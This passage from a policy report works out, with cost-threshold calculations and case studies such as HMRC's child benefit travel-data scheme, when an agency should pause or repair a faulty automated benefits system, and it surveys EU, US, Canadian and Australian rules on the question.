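- *C* be the weekly cost of a pause, including any extra errors by the fallback process.

If she leaves the system running, the expected harm is π*H*. If she pauses it, she pays *C* for certain and the expected harm falls to π(1 − *R*)*H*. Pausing is therefore better when *C* + π(1 − *R*)*H* < π*H*, which simplifies to

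π*RH* > *C*.

The system is worth pausing once the probability of a fault exceeds *C*/(*RH*).

Suppose an agency makes 40,000 decisions a week, and 2% of them are wrongful refusals when the system is working properly. A fault would raise this to 6%, adding 1,600 wrongful refusals a week. If each does £300 of harm, *H* is £480,000.

During a pause, staff would decide the cases by hand. They would wrongly refuse 160 more people than a sound system would, which is £48,000 of harm, and their wages would cost an extra £72,000. *C* is therefore £120,000. The pause would prevent only 90% of the harm from a fault, or £432,000, because some refusals are already in the post. The threshold is 120,000/432,000, or about 28%.

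This threshold is far below proof, so an official who waits until she is nearly certain will lose a lot. If the chance of a fault is 50%, each week of delay costs £96,000 more on average than a pause. An agency that pauses systems when the chance of a fault is just over 28% will find no fault about seven times in ten. Those pauses are not over-corrections, even though they will look foolish afterwards.

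If 5% of systems like this one have a fault at any given time, the odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. To reach the threshold odds of 5 to 13, the official needs evidence that is about seven times as likely if the system has a fault as if it doesn't. A random audit of 400 files could provide it. Finding 17 wrongful refusals would be enough, since that is about 15 times as likely at a 6% rate as at 2%, but finding 16 is only about five times as likely. If a supplier had just changed an important file and the chance of a fault started at 25%, 15 wrongful refusals would be enough.

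Doctors use nearly the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) builds on Pauker and Kassirer's model for deciding when to treat a patient who may have a disease. Its threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the product of the harm of the disease and the share of it that treatment prevents. The result is then multiplied by a weight for how much the patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease.

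Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk twice. Suppose the official thinks there is a 40% chance of a fault, and a colleague tells her that the expected harm is £192,000 a week. That figure already includes the 40% chance, because a real fault would do £480,000 of harm a week. A pause would prevent 90% of the expected harm, or about £173,000, which is more than the pause costs. If she multiplies by 40% again, she gets £69,000 and wrongly leaves the system running.

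### How the threshold moves

The level of certainty that justifies intervention varies from case to case. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples. A doctor may treat malaria even when the diagnosis isn't very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but will want to be almost certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy. The table varies the agency's example in similar ways.

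| Situation | Harm prevented if there is a fault (*RH*) | Cost of acting (*C*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | £432,000 | £120,000 | 28% |
| One wrongly refused person in 100 loses their home | £864,000 | £168,000 | 19% |
| Back payments reduce the harm to £100 a person | £144,000 | £88,000 | 61% |
| Staff wrongly refuse 4% by hand | £432,000 | £312,000 | 72% |
| Staff take over only the suspect cases | £288,000 | £30,000 | 10% |

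In the second row, losing a home counts as £30,000 of harm, which adds £300 to the average harm of a wrongful refusal. This doubles *H* but doesn't halve the threshold, because people whom staff wrongly refuse during the pause can also lose their homes. Counting each pound a claimant loses as two pounds of public money would have the same effect.

The fourth row shows how much the decision depends on the fallback process. Staff who wrongly refuse 4% of applicants are better than a faulty system at 6% but much worse than a sound one at 2%. The official should then pause the system only if a fault is fairly likely.

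In the last row, staff decide by hand only the applications that rely on a recently changed income file. This partial fix is cheap, but it would prevent just 60% of the harm because the file may not be the only problem. At a 30% chance of a fault, a full pause is worth £9,600 a week on average and the partial fix is worth £56,400. The full pause is better only if the chance of a fault is above about 62%. An official who compares a full pause only with doing nothing could over-correct by pausing the system once the chance passes the 28% threshold.

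### When another week of evidence is worth its cost

The official may also be able to audit some files before deciding. Suppose a replacement system will arrive in eight weeks, and pausing the current one requires hiring temporary staff for the whole period. She puts the chance of a fault at 30%. Auditing 400 files takes a week and costs £30,000, at three hours a file and £25 an hour. The table compares two options with leaving the system running for eight weeks, assuming the audit gives the right answer.

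| | If there is a fault | If there is no fault | Average at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause now for eight weeks | £2,496,000 better | £960,000 worse | £77,000 better |
| Audit, then pause for seven weeks if there is a fault | £2,154,000 better | £30,000 worse | £625,000 better |

The audit is clearly worth its cost, even though any fault would harm people for another week. If the agency pauses the system whenever the audit finds 15 or more wrongful refusals, it will make each kind of mistake (pausing a sound system or leaving a faulty one running) about 2% of the time. These mistakes lower the average gain by only about £21,000.

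Auditing first is the best option when the chance of a fault is between about 1% and 73%. Below that range the audit isn't worth £30,000, and above it the agency should pause at once. Medicine has two similar thresholds, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* traces to work by Pauker in 1980. Doctors do nothing when a disease is very unlikely, treat without further tests when it is likely enough, and order tests when the probability is in between.

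The range narrows when there is less to gain from learning more. With only two weeks until the replacement arrives, it runs from 10% to 38%. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a related result for organisations deciding whether to adopt a new technology, in which the two thresholds converge as uncertainty falls.

Accurate evidence that arrives slowly can be worth less than rough evidence that arrives quickly. In the agency's example, a free and flawless review that took four weeks would be worth about £374,000, much less than the one-week audit. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, which concerns tests of whether chemicals are toxic, also includes a cost of delay. For clinical trials, *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* subtracts the cost of the study and the health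 benefits that patients may miss while they wait from the value of the information. Collecting more data is worthwhile as long as the result is positive.

All this changes if the agency can end the pause whenever it likes. It can then audit old files while the system is off, so it doesn't need to keep the system running to learn. The agency should pause the system during the audit if the chance of a fault is above 28%. At 30%, pausing for that week is £9,600 better than waiting, and at 20% it is £33,600 worse. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes the same choice for a health authority, which can approve a treatment while researchers collect more data or withhold approval until they finish. Withholding it may make more sense when approval would be hard to reverse.

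Testing a repair before relying on it also takes time. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, compared ways of responding when a model's accuracy may be declining, using 13 data streams. Their own policy tried out each retrained model on part of the work and restored the old one if the new one did badly. When retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, skipping the trial worked better on 11 of the 13 streams. When retraining was counted as worse than that, the cautious policy beat both doing nothing and two simpler retraining policies on four streams. No policy was best everywhere, although Sadeghian and colleagues had predicted that theirs would be.

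### An alarm is only as useful as the response

The rule also explains why an accurate alarm may not be worth acting on. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that predict when a simulated robot arm will fail at a task. They saved the simulation at many points and ran it again from those points, more than 128,000 times in total, to see whether the robot would recover if it continued or if it followed a scripted recovery routine. They also calculated how much would be lost by stopping the robot and starting again.

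One robot model failed in 14% of its attempts. A monitor that checked whether the arm was still making progress caught 88% of those failures, but usually late. Stopping a failing attempt that late saved the equivalent of about 0.09 restarts, while stopping a successful one lost the equivalent of about 1.24, or 14 times as much. Successful attempts also outnumbered failed ones by about six to one, so the monitor would do more harm than good if it interrupted more than 1.01% of the successful attempts. It interrupted 7.25%. Even for a detector that caught every failure immediately, the limit would be only about 2% to 3%.

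The real monitors scored better on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. But stopping the robot after an alarm was not clearly cheaper than never intervening in any of 15 comparisons. Losses were 3 to 13 times smaller when the same alarms triggered the recovery routine, but the main tests still showed no clear benefit. One monitor did save money in three of six tests on weakened robots, which failed more often.

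A government can't use these numbers to decide how many false alarms to accept. The experiments were simulated, and in all 262 failures the robot ran out of time. A failed attempt wasted a little time and hurt nobody. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also had to assume the costs, and in their main analysis a restart cost as much as ten typical successful attempts. In the agency's example, a justified pause gains £312,000 a week and a needless one loses £120,000, so the agency can accept far more false alarms than the robot's operator. A government can still use the method, which is to judge an alarm together with the response it triggers.

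Interventions can also spoil work that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, a preprint from the AI company Writer, tested a critic that warned AI agents when they seemed likely to fail. Let *p* be the share of tasks an agent fails without help, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins. Intervention helps when *pr* > (1 − *p*)*d*, or

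*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

The critic was good at telling failures from successes, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet on a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38% when the critic intervened. In a 50-task pilot on simulated household tasks, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time without help, which is above that threshold, so intervention should have helped a little. In the full test, intervention raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, but that was the best result of four versions, so some of the gain may be luck.

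An agency could run a similar pilot by sending some randomly chosen cases to its fallback staff before it has to rely on them. It would need many more than 50 cases, because a 2% error rate produces only one error in 50 cases on average.

How much a pause would help also depends on the cause of the errors. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, argues that whether to stop, retry or switch to another model depends on why the agent is failing. If a benefits system refuses people because their records are incomplete, staff who work from the same records may refuse them too. *R* would then be small, and a pause would do little good even if the fault were certain.

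### Scoring by severity, frequency and detectability

Many organisations rank problems by scores instead of estimating how likely they are and how much harm they would do. In failure mode and effects analysis, which has long been common in the aerospace and car industries, a team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the three scores and deals first with the failures that have the highest results.

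These scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying severity by frequency gives a number with no clear meaning. Suppose a team scores severity from 1 to 3. Problem A scores 3 for severity and 1 for frequency, and problem B scores 2 for each, so B comes out worse, by 4 to 3. If the team relabels its top severity level as 10, the order of the levels stays the same, but A comes out worse, by 10 to 4.

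Multiplying also lets a good score on one scale offset a terrible one on another. Quality Digest compares a failure that can kill a customer, with scores of 10, 8 and 3, to a minor annoyance with scores of 3, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 240. The older method therefore required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its overall score, and a newer car industry manual gives severity the most weight.

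Broad risk categories can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example in which one pipe leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. A military risk table rates the second leak higher because each spill is worse, but the first pipe loses 52.5 pounds a week.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared teams' scores for possible failures in the use of two antibiotics with incidents reported at two English hospitals. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents. Nine were of kinds the teams had not thought of, and seven of those were missed doses. The sample is small and staff don't report every incident, but a scoring system can't rank a failure that nobody has listed. Shebl and colleagues still found the method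 useful for understanding how a process works.

Scores of this kind are still in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes an AI developer that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to get a risk score between 1 and 64. The reviewers could not tell how the company scores each component.

Krisper objects that making a hazard easier to detect lowers its score without making it less severe. That is true of a single accident, but a fault in a benefits system does harm every week until somebody corrects it, so early detection reduces the total harm. The agency can estimate this total directly by multiplying the weekly harm by the number of weeks the fault is likely to last. A fault that does £20,000 of harm a week for 30 weeks is three times as bad as one that does £100,000 a week for two. Even rough figures are better than ranks, because other people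 can check and dispute them.

### Rights and unlawful decisions

The rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, but some people think that certain harms don't belong in such a sum. Pausing the system costs £3 per decision, and the agency would find it hard to tell a family that can't buy food that it left a faulty system running to save that amount on everyone else's application.

*Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) summarises a recommendation by the Council of Europe, an international human rights organisation. The council lists equal treatment, a fair trial, and economic and social rights among the rights that governments often violate when they rely on algorithms. It also says states have a duty to provide effective remedies and take precautionary measures. If those duties are real, they still hold when a remedy costs more than it saves.

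Every way of paying benefits, including by hand, wrongly refuses some people, so an absolute right never to be wrongly refused would forbid them all. Rights to equal treatment, to a reason and to an appeal that works are easier to defend. The agency can first rule out any response that violates these rights, then use the calculation to choose among the rest. People will still disagree about which rights should be treated this way.

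A second objection is that an agency must stop making unlawful decisions whatever the consequences. This is right, and an official who kept a scheme like Robodebt running because it saved money would be misusing the rule. Officials can still use the calculation to choose between lawful ways of stopping.

The decision is harder when the agency only suspects that its decisions are unlawful, as Australian officials did in 2014. If the suspicion is correct, every decision made by that method is affected, so *H* is very large and even a small π can justify stopping. A firm legal opinion also costs little by comparison. The Australian government unlawfully claimed more than A$30 million a month on average, so an opinion costing, say, A$100,000 would have been worth buying even with only a slim chance of stopping the scheme.

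### Unknown probabilities and precaution

An official who doesn't know π, the chance of a fault, can often choose a response from a rough estimate. If she thinks it is between 35% and 80%, pausing is better than doing nothing at every value in that range. If she thinks it is between 15% and 60%, a full pause may or may not be worthwhile, but taking over only the suspect cases is better than either a full pause or doing nothing. If the range is so wide that no single response is best throughout it, she has a good reason to pay for an audit.

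Others would ignore the probability of a fault and plan only for the worst case. If there is a fault, leaving the system on costs £480,000 a week and pausing it costs £168,000, so they would always pause. But the worst case is the same even in a week with no complaints, so the agency would have to pause a sound system permanently.

The precautionary principle is usually more moderate than this. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A threshold of 28% is consistent with that. A stronger version would require the agency to prove that the system is safe before using it. This is sensible when a mistake could make people lose their homes and a pause would only delay some letters. But it doesn't help when the fallback process can also do serious harm,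 because nobody has proved that the fallback is safe either.

### Questions to settle before the calculation

Before estimating any of these numbers, the official should check whether the law allows the agency to make decisions this way, and whether any possible response would violate a right she has no authority to trade away. She should also ask whether the system is worth having when it works. In *To AI or Not to AI*, a guide from the American advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, Srinivasan and Laird (2025) argue that a public agency should use AI only if it is both effective and necessary.

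During the pandemic, California bought a tool to detect fraudulent benefit claims. It led the state to invalidate 1.1 million claims, more than half of which were legitimate. Fixing the software is not enough if a state rejects claims solely because the software flagged them.

Srinivasan and Laird also want agencies to compare AI with other solutions before buying it and again while using it. Virginia already requires its agencies to establish that AI is the best of several options. An agency that has never made this comparison will struggle to estimate *C* when it suspects a fault, because it won't know how many mistakes its staff would make without the software.

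## Rules that fix in advance when to act

Officials usually weigh whether to pause a system after complaints have arrived, when someone's budget or reputation depends on the answer, as happened with Robodebt. An agency can avoid some of this pressure by working out when to intervene before it switches the system on, and writing this down as a trigger, a condition that obliges someone to review or stop the system.

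A trigger makes a bad audit harder to ignore, because an official who wants to do so has to explain why the agreed level no longer applies. It also makes panic less likely. If a newspaper reports three distressing cases, an official can check whether the audit result is near the agreed level before she does anything drastic. An official who pauses a system on her own judgement and finds no fault has to defend the resulting backlog alone, but her superiors share the responsibility if they signed the rule she followed.

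### What a usable trigger contains

A usable trigger specifies a measure, the level that prompts action, the person who must act, a deadline, and a default action that takes effect if that person does nothing. The DWP has promised to consider alternatives if its Universal Credit model performs worse than hoped, but this promise is not yet a trigger because it doesn't oblige anyone to act by a particular date. The table gives an example for the agency that makes 40,000 decisions a week and accepts that 2% of them will be wrongful refusals.

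| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Wrongful refusals in a random weekly audit of 400 files |
| Level | 15 or more |
| Person | The head of benefit operations |
| Deadline | Two working days after the audit |
| Default action | Staff decide new applications by hand until she signs a decision |

Even if the system is sound, an audit will reach 15 by chance about once every 14 months. The head of operations therefore needs to be able to leave the system on, as long as she gives her reasons in writing.

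Agencies most often forget to set the default action, which is what happens if nobody responds to a warning. In New Zealand, staff reported the problem for three months, but nobody had to answer them by a fixed date, and the system stayed on. If the default is a pause, the system switches off when a manager ignores the warning.

An agency also needs to plan what happens after the trigger. myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, a copy of guidance from the American standards institute NIST, recommends keeping a backup system ready, preserving evidence, finding the root cause and setting criteria for switching a repaired system back on. Without those criteria, a pause can last until someone is willing to risk ending it.

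### From incident to correction in the EU

The European Union's AI Act imposes most of its duties on high-risk uses of AI. These include some that control access to public services, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, who use it. An agency that checks benefits with a system it bought is a deployer, and one that builds its own system is also a provider.

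A provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A deployer must monitor the system during use. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The provider's duty to act and the deployer's duty to suspend use apply as soon as there is reason to suspect a problem, which can be before anyone is harmed.

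The duty to report begins only with a serious incident. This is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the current text of the reporting rules, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach that harms people in several countries. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

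The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This rule sensibly protects the evidence, but a provider rushing to fix a fault could easily break it.

The national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. For some systems, the Commission's AI Office does this job instead. The Office can order a company to open its system to inspection, and can charge a company that refuses up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about high-risk systems through the market surveillance authority.

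### Which EU duties apply now

Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the law postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain the duties to correct and to suspend, but the reporting duty is in a different chapter.

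| Duty or power | Stand-alone systems, such as benefit checks | Systems in regulated products, such as lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Provider corrects or withdraws a system that breaches the Act | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer monitors the system and suspends a dangerous one | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Provider reports serious incidents | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute | 2 August 2026 |
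| Authorities enforce the rules that apply | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives the date for reporting on products, and The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* gives the start of enforcement. The reporting duty for benefit checks should have started on the same day, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in a postponed section, so a supplier could argue that its benefit check is not yet legally high-risk and that it has nothing to report.

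The deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident is also postponed until December 2027. Until then, a provider may have to report incidents that nobody is required to tell it about, even though a benefits agency will usually hear of wrongly stopped payments long before its provider does.

Older systems may stay exempt for longer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the high-risk rules will cover a system already in service only if its design changes significantly after the new dates. It describes the position of public authorities as unclear.

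Officials also lack final guidance on what counts as a serious incident. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). At the end of May 2026, the cited page still offered only the draft.

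### American, Canadian and Australian rules

Federal agencies in the United States follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memorandum. M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI that determines eligibility for benefits or detects fraud is presumed to be high-impact.

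For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The impact assessment must compare the system with the agency's existing process. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these steps, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

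The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after concluding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision and has to renew the waiver every year. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, but the memorandum doesn't require it to publish its reasons for switching a system off. Outsiders can therefore check the waivers more easily than they can check whether the April deadline had any effect.

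M-25-21 excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule, so a federal agency could run the same scheme without triggering these requirements. The EU's definition of AI has a similar gap.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making is broader and covers many rule-based systems. Departments must assess a system's possible impact before using it and assign it to one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision and the department must have a backup process ready. These requirements reduce the harm an error can do and the disruption a pause would cause. Departments must also monitor outcomes, but the directive does not set an error rate at which they must stop using a system, so officials decide when to pause it.

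Australia's technical standard for government AI comes closest to an automatic stop. *Statement 36* recommends that agencies set up software to restore the last stable version of a system after a critical failure they have defined in advance. For any other failure, a person should analyse the problem and decide what to do. This is a good division because software can undo a bad update in minutes and the previous version is usually a tolerable fallback.

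The value of a rule for restoring an earlier version after a critical failure depends on what the agency counts as critical. A system that refuses benefits to the wrong people may still run quickly and never crash, so it could pass an ordinary technical health check. Restoring an earlier version also can't help if every version has the fault, as in New Zealand, where the problem was in the law, and in Robodebt, which used averaging from the start.

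### Harm or numbers

The EU's reporting trigger depends on harm, while the audit trigger in the table depends on a number. A harm trigger is better for rare, severe errors, which a random audit will usually miss. But it works only after someone has been harmed and officials agree that the harm was serious enough.

The second condition leaves them room to delay. DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism of undefined or vague terms in the EU's definition, and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of judging the threshold uniformly as a key problem.

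The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) tries to clarify the terms by limiting fundamental-rights reporting to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Commission worries that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That concern is reasonable, but the draft gives no number for "large scale", so an official who would rather not report can call the scale small.

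The date on which an organisation "becomes aware" of an incident is just as flexible. Under a 15-day limit, New Zealand's ministry would have had to report by 15 May if it became aware when a member of staff raised the problem on 30 April, but by 28 August if it became aware when senior leaders learned of it on 13 August. Counting from the first written staff complaint would remove the ambiguity, although some complaints will turn out to be mistaken.

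Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument, but people can manipulate the counts. Suppose an agency must act if an audit finds at least 15 wrongful refusals. If the audit finds 18 and reviewers reclassify four as "unclear", the count drops to 14 and nobody has to act. Officials could also concede appeals before a hearing so that those cases don't count as losses. An agency can make manipulation harder by having someone outside the benefits team run the audit and by publishing the unclear cases too.

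A badly chosen level causes trouble even when everyone is honest. If the agency in the table set its level at 12 instead of 15, a sound system would reach it about every nine weeks, and managers would soon start signing the form without reading the files. A level can also be far too high. London's Metropolitan Police has aimed for no more than one false facial recognition alert per 1,000 faces, which would allow 34 false alerts in an average Essex deployment.

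An agency needs at least one trigger each for audit results, severe harm and legal doubt, and any one of them should be enough to require a decision. Legal doubt needs its own trigger because some faults cause neither poor audit results nor obvious injury. When Australian officials received draft advice that Robodebt's income averaging was unlawful, for example, a trigger could have required the department's chief lawyer to obtain a final opinion within 30 days, and stopped the scheme if she did not.

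### A benefit check that wrongly stops 500 payments

Suppose a national agency buys a machine learning model to check whether people still qualify for a benefit. Staff discover that the model, which is still running, has wrongly stopped 500 payments over the past fortnight.

If all the EU duties were in force, the agency would first need to establish what error rate the supplier had promised. The draft guidance defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the technical documents state. If the model checked 10,000 eligible people and wrongly stopped payments to 500, that would match a documented error rate of 5%, which the agency had agreed to. The supplier could then say that there was no malfunction, although 500 people would still be missing their money. If the documented rate was 1%, the agency should have expected only about 100 wrongful stops.

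If the stated rate was 1%, the agency now has reason to think the model endangers people's rights, so it should suspend the model and inform the supplier and the authority. Whether this is also a serious incident depends on details the agency may not have yet. If the model stopped payments mainly to one ethnic group, the case resembles the Commission's examples, which all involve discrimination. If the 500 people have nothing in common, officials could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as "large scale". But if one of them was hospitalised because she couldn't afford food, that alone could make it a serious incident, since the draft includes hospitalisation and harm caused indirectly.

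If the agency concludes that the incident is serious, it has 24 hours under the draft to tell the supplier. If the supplier doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the agency takes over the supplier's duties. The supplier's report is due within 15 days of the discovery, and the authority then has seven days to act. If the model kept wrongly stopping payments at the same rate for those 22 days, it would stop nearly 800 more. The reporting deadlines can help other agencies that use the same model, but only the duty to suspend the model protects this agency's claimants in the meantime.

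At a federal agency in the United States, the model would presumably count as high-impact, so the agency must already have a plan to stop using it when it "is not performing at an appropriate level". Vought lets the agency set that level. If the agency had written down 1%, its plan should now take effect. Without a number, its managers would have to decide under pressure whether 500 wrongful stops are too many, which a trigger should prevent.

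The agency would have to offer the 500 people a human review and a chance to appeal, but M-25-21 sets no deadline for reporting the errors outside the agency. If the agency had skipped the impact assessment without a waiver, it would have to stop using the model even if the model had never made a mistake.

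## Choosing between repair, pause and withdrawal

When a trigger is met, an official must respond, but she can usually choose how strongly. Her options range from reading more files to scrapping the system, and she can combine them. The table lists the options roughly in order of strength.

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running | How easily the agency can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
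| Closer monitoring | Nothing yet | Every decision, right or wrong | At once |
| Redress for individuals | Losses of people the agency has identified | The cause of the errors | Hardly at all, once it has paid |
| Softer consequences | Most of the harm from a wrong flag | The wrong flags | Easily, by changing the procedure |
| Human review | Errors that reviewers notice | Errors they miss or share | Easily, though hiring reviewers takes time |
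| Narrower scope | Decisions about one region, group or data source | Everything else | Easily |
| Changed threshold or model | The fault, or some errors of one kind | Any new errors the change creates | Easily for the software, less so for decisions it has made |
| Pause | New decisions by the system | Past decisions, and errors by the fallback process | Easily at first, harder as a backlog grows |
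| Withdrawal | All further use | Past decisions, and errors by the fallback process | With difficulty, once staff and contracts have gone |

An official who doesn't yet know what went wrong should lean towards responses she can undo, because a wrong guess then does less harm. But a mild response can hide a fault. If an agency replaces suspensions with phone calls, complaints will fall even though the software flags just as many people wrongly. The agency then needs random audits to find the errors that complaints used to reveal.

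### Does human review work?

Governments often write human review into law as a safeguard. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals that call for it. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by software.

Green argues that these policies have two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking the policies require. The policies also make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person who makes the final decision and blame her when something goes wrong.

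He wants an agency to justify in writing both the algorithm and the human check, with evidence that the check works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms or remove the person who checks them.

Human review can sometimes correct for algorithmic errors. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, who could look up a family's real history, partly made up for miscalculated risk scores.

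Review can be worth having even when reviewers miss most errors. An agency could measure how many they catch by planting 100 wrong flags among their ordinary files. If the reviewers reject 30, review is a useful addition to a sound system but a poor response to a serious fault, because 70% of the wrong flags still get through.

Green's proposal also has a gap, because approval before adoption covers the system as the agency described it, but later changes introduce many faults. Both his criticism and this gap apply to Britain's attempt to find parents who had emigrated but were still claiming child benefit.

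### The child benefit pilot and what changed after it

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. It may have no contact with a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday, so payments can continue for years after a family leaves the country. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these families using Home Office travel records.

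In the pilot, from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office sent back the details of those who appeared from airline data to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. It warned that the data couldn't establish where someone lived, since airlines record passengers before departure and some never board.

Experienced staff first checked payroll tax records and excluded 527 people from the inquiry who seemed to be working in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence. It eventually found 2,245 of them (61%) ineligible.

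The pilot had a sensible scope, but its consequences were too harsh. HMRC stopped the money of 1,411 eligible families before asking them any questions. A month's notice would have cost only about £150 per ineligible family, since the average family receives about £37 a week. HMRC later estimated savings equivalent to roughly £6,300 per ineligible claimant.

HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025 with three changes:

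- **The employment check.** The experienced staff weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. It moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped.
- **The letter.** People who had travelled to countries in the European Economic Area received a 14-page form with 73 questions. The pilot's form had 14 questions.
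- **The look-back period.** The travel data now covered absences over five years instead of 12 months. Nobody at HMRC had planned this, and staff noticed only after the rollout had begun. It raised the risk of questioning parents about an absence that ended before their child was born.

A cross-government board had approved the data sharing based on the pilot. HMRC did not have to tell the board about changes to how staff handled cases, and did not. Such approvals would protect people better if they lapsed whenever the agency made a major change.

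HMRC says staff, not software, made every decision to suspend a payment. Those staff still suspended payments to more than 14,000 eligible families, which supports Green's argument. But human reviewers also removed the 527 cases in the pilot, and those reviewers had payroll records.

### The halt in October 2025

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and several thousand a week by October, for a total of 23,794. The table shows what happened to the phone lines.

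| Week starting | New enquiries | Calls handled | Calls as a share of active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 403 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 1,486 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16% |

In early October, the calls alone justified spending a day checking files, but not a halt. HMRC expected more calls as it sent more letters, and the share had reached 10% in August, when numbers were small. Payroll records later cleared 22% of all the cases, so a random sample of 100 files would have contained about 22 people with evidence of a job in Britain. In the pilot, staff had removed such people before anyone lost a payment.

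HMRC realised around the middle of October that it had to act, yet the following week was its busiest. After 19 October it suspended child benefit for about 5,600 more families, nearly a quarter of the total. The halt to new enquiries at the end of the month was therefore about two weeks late. Its scope was right because it ended new suspensions without giving up a useful source of data. HMRC denied pausing the scheme, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, although it had stopped opening cases.

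HMRC made repairs quickly. By mid-November, temporary staff had learned a simplified payroll check and used it to clear 5,327 people, whose payments resumed automatically. HMRC let others confirm their eligibility by phone and gave everyone four more weeks to reply.

This was too little for families the payroll check had not cleared. Their payments stayed suspended while HMRC worked through the cases, and about 3,400 eligible families still had no decision in mid-November. The check can't help people who are self-employed or living on benefits.

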